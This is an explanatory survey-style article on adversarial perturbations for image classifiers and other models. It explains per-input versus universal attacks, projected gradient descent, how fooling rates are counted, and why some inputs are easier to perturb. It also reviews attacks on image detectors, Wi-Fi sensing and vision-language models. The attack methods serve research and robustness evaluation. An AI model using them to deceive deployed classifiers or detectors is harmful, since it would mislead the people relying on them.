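# Why Adversarial Perturbations Fool Some Inputs and Not Others, and What This Does to Labelled Datasets

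## Per-input and universal perturbations, and how their success is counted

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model err. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort photographs into fixed classes such as "cat" or "truck". Someone who knows the network's internals can compute a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes the network classify a photograph of a cat as a truck, though a person still sees the same cat.

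An attacker can compute such a pattern separately for each photograph, which is a per-input perturbation, or add one pattern unchanged to every photograph, which is a universal perturbation. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single pattern could change the label that a leading classifier of the time gave to most images, though never to all. The success of a universal perturbation is therefore measured as the percentage of images whose label changes. This percentage depends on how large the pattern may be, how the attacker computes it, and which images are counted.

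### Scores, labels and the size of a perturbation

A classifier gives an image x a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If "cat" scores 4.1, "dog" 3.2 and "truck" −1.0, the prediction is "cat", with a margin of 0.9 over "dog". A perturbation δ changes the predicted label when it makes another class score higher than "cat".

Any image can become any other if the change is large enough, so the attacker works under a norm budget ε, a cap on the size of δ. Two ways of measuring size are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, and a budget of ε = 8/255 means that none of them may move by more than 8 levels. A pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) can end up anywhere between (112, 56, 192) and (128, 72, 208), and every other pixel in the image may move just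 as far at the same time. (The fraction appears because researchers usually rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1.)

The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it caps their combined size but lets the attacker choose how to distribute them. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of about 2.3 levels in every value, or 127 levels in one value and none elsewhere. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times that budget.

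The usual budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. These limits are meant to ensure that no permitted change alters what the picture shows. Work on universal perturbations tends to allow larger changes. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives ℓ∞ 10/255 as the popular choice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used that value and also an ℓ2 budget of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, each about 4% of the norm of an average ImageNet picture. Success rates for universal and per-input perturbations may therefore come from different budgets, in which case comparing them means little. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and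 colleagues, 2021) holds both the budget and the method of computation fixed, which makes it the most useful single source on how the two kinds differ.

### Projected gradient descent, for one image and for many

An untargeted attack aims for any change of label, or any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one class t that the attacker picks in advance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works for both. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it as the standard attack.

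PGD uses a loss, a number that is high when the model assigns low probability to a given label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. In an untargeted attack on an image with correct label y, the attacker tries to increase the loss for y as follows.

1. Start from a blank perturbation, or from a random one within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It gives, for every colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. Move every value one small step in that direction.
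3. Project the result back into the budget, that is, replace it with the nearest perturbation that the budget permits. Under ℓ∞ this means cutting any change larger than ε back to ε. Under ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its norm is ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

For the ℓ∞ norm, one round of this is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\left[\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x+\delta, y)\right)\right]$$

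where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Park and colleagues take ten steps of size ε/3 for their per-input perturbations. With ε = 8/255, a colour value whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by 2.7 levels, then 5.3, then 8. The fourth step would take it to 10.7, and the projection returns it to 8. To aim at a class t, the attacker puts t in place of y and steps the other way, so that the loss for t falls.

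PGD is a search, so it can miss the strongest perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested how much it misses by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but with nearly the same final loss, so another start would rarely have done much better. This is good evidence that PGD is close to the best attack that uses only gradients. A far stronger perturbation could still exist if it is isolated and hard to find, so a failed attack on an image doesn't prove that the image is safe.

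The universal version changes one thing. The attacker collects a base set of K images and replaces the loss on one image with the average over all of them:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L(x_i + \delta,\, t)$$

The gradient steps and the projection are unchanged, and there is still only one δ. At K = 1 this is the ordinary per-input attack. With a large and varied base set, the final δ also works on many images the attacker never used, and applying it to a new image takes one addition.

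A universal perturbation therefore cannot beat per-input ones at the same budget, provided that the attacker finds the best perturbation in each case. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) explain why in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*. An attacker who may choose a separate perturbation for every image can still choose the universal one every time, so this freedom cannot lower the average loss.

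Averaging the loss over images causes a problem in untargeted attacks. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a perturbation could in principle maximise the average by driving the loss on a single image towards infinity while every other image keeps its label. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, therefore cap the loss that any one image can contribute. Mummadi and colleagues also cap it, at the value where the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. Targeted attacks don't have this problem, because they minimise a loss that cannot fall below zero.

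### What counts as a success

Suppose that an attacker adds one universal perturbation, aimed at the class "bird", to ten images. The images and labels here are invented.

| Image | Correct class | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | bird |
| 2 | cat | cat | bird |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| 4 | dog | dog | bird |
| 5 | dog | dog | cat |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog |
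| 7 | dog | bird | bird |
| 8 | bird | bird | bird |
| 9 | bird | bird | bird |
| 10 | bird | bird | bird |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined the fooling rate as the share of all images whose predicted label changes. The predictions for images 1, 2, 4 and 5 change, so the rate is 4/10, or 40%. This definition does not depend on the correct class. If the model had classified image 10, which shows a bird, as a cat before the perturbation and as a bird after it, the correction would have counted as a fooling.

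Other papers count wrong predictions. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), on classifiers that recognise radio transmitters by their signals, divides the number of wrong predictions after the attack by the number of all inputs. That gives 5/10 here, because it includes image 7, which the model got wrong both before and after the attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through the audio channel of multimodal models, counts only inputs that the model got right beforehand, so that the model's ordinary mistakes do not inflate the attack's score. This rule excludes image 7, so the rate is 4/9, or 44%.

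The name of a success measure doesn't show which counting rule a paper uses. *SAIPAS* (2025), on recognizing objects in radar images, reports a "fooling rate" and cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for it, but computes it over correctly classified images only. This restriction also makes it harder to compare models. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) points out that two models get different images right, so their success rates can refer to different sets of images even when both start from the same list.

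For targeted attacks the spread is wider, from 50% to 70% on the same set of predictions. The targeted success rate ρ is the share of perturbed images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Park and colleagues define it over all inputs, as does *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019). In the table that gives 7/10, or 70%, but three of the seven images are photographs of actual birds. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) leaves out images whose correct class is the target, which lowers the rate to 4/7, or 57%. Keeping only the images that the model classified correctly, birds included, gives 6/9, or 67%. Dropping every image that the model already labelled "bird", including image 7, gives 3/6, or 50%, and only this last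 rate measures what the perturbation did.

How much this matters depends on the number of classes and the strength of the attack. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10's test set, so a perturbation of zero has a targeted success rate of 10% on a perfect classifier. If a real perturbation leaves the target-class images still classified as the target, a reported success rate of 80% corresponds to 78% on the other nine classes, but a reported 20% corresponds to only 11%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the target-class images contribute only 0.1%, which is negligible.

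Defenders report robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves it efficiently. They run four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that the model still classifies correctly, and report the share still correct at the end. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a fifth attack might fool the model on more images. In the table, the model classifies five of the ten images correctly after the attack, but that 50% is its accuracy under one particular perturbation, and its robust accuracy could be far lower.

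Robust accuracy also doesn't separate the errors a model makes without an attack from those the attack causes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench* for ℓ∞ 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unperturbed test images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The model therefore fails on 24.7% of all test images under attack, while the attack succeeds on 19.6% of the images the model had classified correctly. This distinction hardly matters for an undefended classifier facing per-input attacks, since almost every image is misclassified. It matters for attacks that succeed on only some images, such as universal perturbations.

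### Features, and the images on which the attack fails

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes robust from non-robust features. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have zero mean and unit variance. In a task with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, it measures a feature's usefulness by its correlation with the correct label, the average of y · f(x). A useful feature is robust if this correlation stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for every image, and non-robust if the attacker can reverse it. The shape of a cat's head is plausibly robust at the usual perturbation budgets, but a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats may not be.

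Ilyas and colleagues used the distinction to build training sets in which each perturbed image carries the attack's target t as its label. For example, a cat image perturbed towards "bird" is labelled "bird". The label looks wrong to a person, but the source model, against which the attacker computed the perturbation, classifies the image as a bird. That classification is the reason for thinking that the image now contains something characteristic of birds.

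When the attack fails, the model's classification does not match the target label. Suppose a dataset builder wants to label the ten images above this way. Images 1, 2 and 4 are straightforward. Images 3 and 6 carry the same perturbation, but the model still classifies them as a cat and a dog, and it classifies image 5, a dog, as a cat. The builder can label these three "bird" anyway, restore their correct labels, or leave them out, and must choose before anyone can train a model on the dataset.

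## How much less a universal perturbation achieves at the same norm

The argument that limits a universal perturbation's average loss also limits its success rate. Let s(x, δ) be 1 if the perturbation δ fools the model on image x, and 0 if it does not. For every image x and every δ within the budget ε,

$$s(x,\delta) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon} s(x,\delta')$$

because δ is itself one of the candidates on the right-hand side. Averaging over all images preserves the inequality, and the average on the right does not depend on δ, so the inequality also holds for the best δ:

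$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[s(x,\delta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon} s(x,\delta')\Big]$$

The left-hand side is the highest success rate any universal perturbation can reach, and the right-hand side is the highest that per-input perturbations can reach. They are equal only if one permitted perturbation fools the model on every image that any permitted perturbation can make it misclassify.

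A linear classifier with two classes can meet this condition or fail it, depending on the attacker's goal. Suppose it predicts "cat" when w · x + b is positive and "dog" otherwise, where w is a fixed list of weights, one for each colour value. Adding δ changes every image's score by w · δ. If the attacker wants the output "cat", the δ that raises the score most is the same for every image, so a universal perturbation does exactly as well as per-input ones. If the attacker wants any change of label, the score has to rise for dogs and fall for cats. With equal numbers of both and a large enough limit on the norm, per-input perturbations fool the classifier on every image, while a universal one fools it on half of them.

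Mummadi and colleagues study cases between these extremes. They split a batch of images into groups and give each group one shared perturbation. When two groups merge, the attacker has to use the same perturbation for both, so the highest possible average loss cannot rise as the groups grow from one image to two, four and eight, and it never drops below the universal value.

We can't tell from this how large the gap is for real networks, but *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. The paper's method trains networks to be provably robust to universal perturbations by training on each image with perturbations computed for the other images in its batch. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the resulting network classified 63.12% of unperturbed images correctly. When Xu and Singh also trained on each image with its own perturbation,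 that figure fell to 50.24%, while the accuracy they could prove under a universal perturbation barely changed, from 39.88% to 40.06%.

### Building a universal perturbation from small pushes

The algorithm with which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations does not minimise an average loss, as projected gradient descent does. It counts changed labels, and it assembles the universal perturbation out of small per-input ones:

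1. Start with δ = 0, a base set of images, a budget ε and a fooling rate to aim for.
2. Take the next image x. If the model already gives x + δ a different label from x, skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push r, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that carries x + δ across the decision boundary, the surface on which the model's predicted label changes. Add r to δ.
4. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it back.
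5. After a full pass through the base set, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached the goal, and otherwise make another pass.

Step 3 uses DeepFool to approximate the smallest push, because nobody can find it exactly for a deep network. A push that flips a later image's label may restore an earlier image's original label, and so may the projection, so the algorithm usually needs several passes. Shuffling the images leads to a different perturbation. Since the algorithm stops once it reaches its goal, its fooling rates are lower bounds on what a universal perturbation could achieve at the same norm.

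Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on six ImageNet classifiers of the time. Their base set held 10,000 training images, ten per class, and they measured the fooling rate on 50,000 validation images that it had not used.

| Network | ℓ2 budget 2,000 | ℓ∞ budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
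| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Fooling rates on the base set were at most 2.4 points higher than on the validation set, so these perturbations worked about as well on new images as on the images used to compute them. Even a perturbation computed from only 500 images, one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

The ranking of the networks depends on the norm. VGG-16 is the most vulnerable of the six under ℓ2 and the second least vulnerable under ℓ∞. The two budgets are also not equivalent, because on a 224 × 224-pixel image the ℓ∞ budget permits an ℓ2 norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the ℓ2 budget.

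These networks are long out of date, but researchers still use the experiment as a benchmark. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) uses the same ℓ∞ budget, base-set sizes (10,000 and 500) and validation set, and several of the same networks. Such papers can compare universal attacks with one another, but they provide little evidence about the gap between universal and per-input attacks, or about current models.

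### Random noise as the lower reference point

Some images lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any change flips their label, so a perturbation's fooling rate needs to be compared with that of random noise of the same size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on CaffeNet at an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, random vectors changed the label of 10% of validation images, while the universal perturbation changed 85%.

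Waris Radji, a student, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*. He used VGG-11 and VOC2012, a dataset with 20 classes and about 5,000 validation images. He computed the perturbation from 1,000 images and aimed for a fooling rate of 80%, but reached only 56% on those images and about 40% on the whole validation set. Random noise needed a norm of 10,000, five times that of the perturbation, to reach the same validation rate.

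Radji's base set came from the validation set, so the 40% includes the 1,000 images used to compute the perturbation. Without them, the rate is about 36%, which is 20 points below the rate on the base set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a base set ten times as large and found almost no difference between the rates on base and new images. When the base set is small, the success rate on it can greatly overstate how well a universal perturbation works on other images.

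### Comparing the two kinds of attack fairly

Universal and per-input success rates can differ for reasons other than universality. The two attacks may use different budgets, norms or rules for counting successes. One may be targeted and the other untargeted, which was enough to open or close the gap in the linear example above. One may also have been optimised far more than the other. The gap looks smaller than it is if the per-input attack is weak, and larger if the universal attack is weak.

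Park and colleagues come closest to removing these differences. They mainly used a ten-class dataset that groups 60 ImageNet classes into broader ones such as "dog", "bird" and "truck", and a ResNet-18 network that classifies 95.7% of the dataset's test images correctly. Both attacks were targeted and used projected gradient descent with the same loss and the same ℓ2 budget of 6.0 on the 0-to-1 colour scale. This equals 1,530 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 2,000 in the older experiments.

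At this budget, the per-input attacks succeeded on every example, while the universal ones succeeded on only a fraction ρ. The paper gives no overall value for ρ. Its plots show success rates for particular target classes, and the target clearly matters, because on CIFAR-10 the optimisation occasionally failed for the targets "bird" and "cat".

The universal attack received more computation than the per-input attacks. Each per-input attack took ten gradient steps from a single start, while the universal attack made up to 100 passes through its base set. Changing the universal attack's settings also had little effect on the outcome, so too little computation is unlikely to explain its failures. A different universal method might still do better, since Park and colleagues chose a simple one and did not try to maximise ρ.

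A success rate of 100% also doesn't show how easily the per-input attack succeeded. Another way to compare perturbations is by the norm each kind needs to achieve a similar result. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 to fool the model on most ImageNet images. They multiply the norm of the smallest per-input perturbation by about 390, the square root of the number of colour values in an image of this size. Dividing 20,000 by 390 gives a typical norm of about 50 for the smallest per-input perturbation. The universal perturbation's norm of 2,000 is about 40 times that and a tenth of the noise's. These are order-of-magnitude figures, but they suggest that a universal perturbation is much less efficient than its fooling rate implies.

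Mummadi and colleagues searched for the smallest universal perturbation, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, that would make an undefended network misclassify 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, the smallest they found was 14.9/255, nearly twice the 8/255 at which per-input attacks almost always succeed. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, whose images are larger, 8.4/255 was enough.

They also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The goal was to make the network output the labelling of one specific, different street scene, and the attack succeeded if on average 95% of pixels matched. A perturbation made for a single photograph had to change colour values by about 3 levels out of 255, while a universal one had to change them by about 20.

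### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies extend the comparison to newer models and other kinds of input, but few match the two attacks as closely as Park and colleagues did.

In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) attacked detectors that separate AI-generated images from real photographs. Their perturbations had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and could change only a horizontal band covering 22% of the image's height, where a meme might have a caption. The perturbations also had to survive the resizing and compression typical of social platforms. With the band at the bottom of the image, a detector built on the CLIP vision model classified 5.5% of generated images as real before the attack, 34.5% under a universal perturbation and 78.0% under per-image perturbations.

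The detector misclassified some of the images counted as fooled even before they were perturbed. If it still misclassified them afterwards, the universal attack succeeded on about 31% of the generated images that the detector had originally caught, and the per-image attack on about 77%. This gap cannot arise because different images need to be pushed towards opposite labels, since every attack tries to change the label from "generated" to "real".

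The size of the gap is less certain because the reported figures are inconsistent. The dataset contains equal numbers of real and generated images, so a detector that misses 78% of the generated ones cannot have an overall accuracy above 61%, yet Budhkar and colleagues report 88.5%. Both figures can be right only if generated images made up less than 15% of the test images, or if the two figures used different decision thresholds. The figures in the universal row are consistent with each other. The two rates may therefore refer to different sets of images, and the difference of 43.5 points is best treated as approximate.

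Budhkar and colleagues generated 100 images from each of ten prompts, on subjects such as wildlife, portraits, protests and street scenes, and the share that passed as real also varied with the prompt.

The spread is much wider in Wi-Fi sensing. A person moving through a room alters the radio signals between a Wi-Fi transmitter and receiver, and a neural network can use the changes to recognise who the person is or what they are doing. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, attacked five network designs on both tasks, using data from a laboratory (NTU-Fi) and from ordinary homes and offices (CSI-Bench). The table gives average success rates for perturbations with a tenth of the signal's energy, or about 32% of its ℓ2 norm.

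| Task and data | Per-input | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, NTU-Fi | 58.9% | 44.7% |
| Activity, CSI-Bench | 59.2% | 46.4% |
| Identity, NTU-Fi | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Identity, CSI-Bench | 1.4% | 5.5% |

For activity recognition, the universal perturbation succeeds about three quarters as often as per-input perturbations. The averages include large differences between networks. On the NTU-Fi activity data, the universal perturbation's success rate ranged from 26.6% for a small convolutional network to 58.1% for a transformer. The averages also combine unrestricted attacks with attacks restricted to patterns that a real radio channel might produce. This restriction cut the universal perturbation's success rate on the CSI-Bench activity data from 72.3% to 20.5%.

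The activity attacks succeeded with any wrong answer, while the identity attacks had to produce a particular person's name. Because the experiment changed the task and the target rule together, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from each, or whether identity recognition is inherently harder to attack.

The last row of the table appears to break the inequality, since the universal attack did better than the per-input one. The inequality holds for the best perturbations at the same norm, so either the attacks failed to find better per-input perturbations or the conditions differed. The norms did differ, because Gopalakrishnan and Hailes scaled each per-input perturbation to the norm of its own signal and the universal perturbation to the average norm of the dataset. This made the universal perturbation relatively larger for weak signals. It is unclear whether this accounts for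 the whole reversal.

Averaging over attack methods can also distort the gap. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared eight ImageNet models, seven of which had learned their image features without labels. The most robust, MoCoV3, lost 54% of its accuracy under per-input attacks and 38% under universal ones. The 54% is an average over several methods, some of them presumably weak, which makes the gap look narrower than it would if both kinds of attack were at full strength.

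There are also settings in which a per-input attack could do little more damage than a universal perturbation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked models that turn microscope images of tissue into numerical features, from which a simple classifier then identifies the tissue. They optimised a single noise pattern to make the features of perturbed images as different as possible from the original features. It reduced accuracy with the model UNI2-h to 12.27% on images not used in the optimisation, where guessing among the nine tissue classes would give about 11%. These images were all stained slides of colorectal tissue, which vary far less than ImageNet images. On slides of other tumours, from a different collection, the same kind of pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20%.

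Vision-language models answer questions about images in free text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, so an attack's measured success depends even more on how success is defined. *VisInject* (2026) tested universal perturbations at ℓ∞ 16/255 on four open models and compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the original image and one to the perturbed image. The perturbations disrupted the answer in 66.4% of pairs, according to an automatic comparison. The content that the attacker wanted to insert appeared in only 50 pairs (0.756%), even on the broadest definition, and word for word in just two.

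Per-image attacks on these models do not reliably succeed either. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted attacks meant, for example, to turn "a military tank" into "an ambulance". They succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but only around 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget tested. The difference between these rates and those in *VisInject* does not measure how much success is lost by using a universal perturbation, because the models and the definitions of success differ. But the low rates on Phi-3.5-Vision show that per-input attacks, which almost always succeed on undefended image classifiers, do not always succeed as often on models that answer in text.

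## Why some inputs are easier to perturb than others

Even when per-input attacks succeed on every image, the smallest perturbation that fools the model can be far smaller than the budget, and its size varies from image to image. To a first approximation, that size depends on how large the image's margin is and how quickly a perturbation can reduce the margin.

### Margin divided by gradient

Let g(x) be the margin over one competing class, so that the label changes when g reaches zero. For a small perturbation δ,

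$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x)\cdot\delta$$

where the gradient ∇g(x) lists, for each colour value, how fast the margin rises as that value increases. The attacker wants ∇g(x) · δ to be as negative as possible. With a perturbation of norm r, the lowest value available is −r‖∇g(x)‖\*. Here ‖·‖\* is the dual norm, the largest dot product that the gradient can have with any perturbation of norm 1. The margin therefore reaches zero at about

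$$r(x) \approx \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_*}$$

For a limit on the ℓ2 norm, the dual norm is also ℓ2, and the best perturbation points directly against the gradient. For a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, because the attacker can change every colour value by the full r in whichever direction lowers the margin. With more than two classes, the attacker computes r for each competing class and takes the smallest.

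*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives this formula, which is exact for linear classifiers. It applies only when the attacker can choose the direction for each image, which a universal perturbation doesn't allow.

Suppose a model gives identical scores to two CIFAR-10 images, A and B, with "cat" ahead of "dog" by a margin of 0.9. The model is therefore equally confident about both. For image A, the gradient of this margin is 0.3 at 100 of the 3,072 colour values and zero at the rest. For image B, it is 0.027 at every colour value.

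| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ℓ2 norm of the gradient | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Smallest ℓ2 perturbation | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| ℓ1 norm of the gradient | 30 | 83 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ perturbation | 7.7/255 | 2.8/255 |

An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 succeeds only on image A. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 succeeds only on image B, and one with a budget of 8/255 succeeds on both. The model's confidence alone can't predict these results, and an image is easy or hard to perturb only relative to a particular norm.

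### Where curvature breaks the estimate

The formula is exact only if the gradient stays the same all the way to the decision boundary, which it generally doesn't in a deep network. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, add a correction for this. Let b be the gradient's ℓ2 norm, u the direction in which the margin falls fastest, and κ the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes along u. Then

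$$g(x+ru) \approx g(x) - br + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa r^2, \qquad r(x) \approx \frac{2g(x)}{b+\sqrt{b^2-2\kappa\, g(x)}}$$

For image B under ℓ2, b is 1.5 and g is 0.9. With no curvature, r is 0.60 as before. If κ is −1, the slope steepens along the way and r falls to 0.51. If κ is 1, the slope flattens and r rises to 0.83. Once κ exceeds 1.25, the number under the square root is negative, so the margin stays above zero and no perturbation along that line succeeds, although the first-order formula still gives 0.60. An attacker may still succeed by changing direction partway.

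The opposite error occurs when an image lies in a flat region with a steep drop just outside it. The gradient at the image is tiny, so the formula gives a large r, even though a modest perturbation would be enough.

DeepFool handles curvature by applying the first-order perturbation, recomputing the gradient at the new point, and repeating until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) examines why and builds on the algorithm to find smaller perturbations.

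Xu and colleagues tested their estimate on an object detector that finds pedestrians in street scenes. An attack succeeded if it made the detector miss at least one person. They computed r for each unperturbed image, then ran PGD for up to 500 steps and recorded the step at which it first succeeded. The rank correlation between r and this step number, where 1 means an identical ordering, was 0.975 on one dataset and 0.922 on the other.

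These figures are not very surprising, because PGD took steps of size 0.005, so the number of steps largely measures the distance to the boundary, which is what the formula estimates. For a second attack, which lowers the detector's confidence that any object is present, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701. The experiments don't show how much the curvature term adds to the plain ratio of margin to gradient.

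### A success rate is one point on a curve

Suppose that an attack always finds the smallest successful perturbation. It then succeeds on an image exactly when r(x) is no larger than the budget, so its success rate is

$$F(\varepsilon) = \text{share of inputs with } r(x) \le \varepsilon$$

An attack's success rate at a given budget is the fraction of images whose smallest successful perturbation fits within that budget, so it is one point on the cumulative distribution of those perturbation sizes. If four images need ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.5, 1, 2 and 6 levels out of 255, the success rate is 50% at 1/255, 75% at 2/255 and 100% at 8/255. On another model, the same images might need 5, 6, 7 and 7.5 levels. The success rate at 8/255 would still be 100%, even though every image is harder to perturb.

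Budgets in work on universal perturbations are usually large enough to hide the variation in this way. On CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fooled the network averaged 0.27% of the image's norm, about a fifteenth of the ℓ2 budget in the early universal experiments. With that budget, an attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each image can fool the network on easy and hard images alike.

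Robustly trained networks, whose training includes perturbed images, show the distribution more clearly because the usual budget falls near the middle of it. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) examined 32 such networks in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For each of 10,000 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, with no limit on its size. They then calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and needed more than 8/255. This share should equal the robust accuracy at 8/255, and it differed from the separately measured value by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

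They add that these distances may mean little for undefended networks, where every image is vulnerable. That is right if we only ask whether an attack at 8/255 succeeds. But the distances still vary between images, and this matters for any attack weak enough to fail on some of them.

### Predicting which inputs are vulnerable

Finding r(x) by running attacks is slow, so researchers have looked for faster methods. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) call an image "attackable" if its smallest ℓ∞ perturbation is below 0.05 and "robust" if it is above 0.39. The many values in between belong to neither group. They wanted to predict both groups for a model not used to train the predictor.

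Raina and Gales measured r for 10,000 images on each of three image classifiers. For each classifier, they trained a small network that used the classifier's internal representation of an image to predict whether the image was attackable, and they averaged the three predictions. They trained and averaged a second set of networks in the same way to predict whether an image was robust. They then tested the predictions on new images and a fourth classifier. For comparison, they ranked the images by confidence, the probability that a model gives to its predicted class, using either the fourth classifier's confidence or the average confidence of the other three.

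In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) repeated the experiment on film reviews and tweets. They used Textfooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, and measured the size of a perturbation as the distance between numerical representations of the original and altered text. They set the thresholds at 0.15 and 0.35.

The table shows how well each method identified two groups of inputs: those that were attackable on all four models and those that were robust on all four. The F1 score combines the share of flagged inputs that belong to the group with the share of the group that the method flags. A perfect score is 1.

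| Group and data | Confidence, fourth model | Confidence, other three | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| Attackable, film reviews | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.281 |
| Attackable, tweets | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.435 |
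| Robust, film reviews | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.302 |
| Robust, tweets | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.091 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because F1 depends on the size of the group. If half of all images are attackable, flagging every image scores 0.67. The trained predictor does best in every row, but its lead is small for attackable images. Its lead also depends on the task covering all four models. In finding images that were robust on the fourth CIFAR-10 classifier, regardless of the other three, that classifier's confidence scored 0.501 and the trained predictor scored 0.435.

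Some of the "robust" images may only have been robust to a poor attack. Raina and Gales measured r with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction given by the gradient at the original image. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.39 shifts them by 99 levels out of 255, which anyone would notice. But curvature can make a single step fail whatever its length, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found that, on some datasets, this method fails on some images however large the step. When Raina and Gales switched to PGD, they lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10. The trained predictor's score for robust images then fell to 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.233 on CIFAR-100, though it still did better than confidence.

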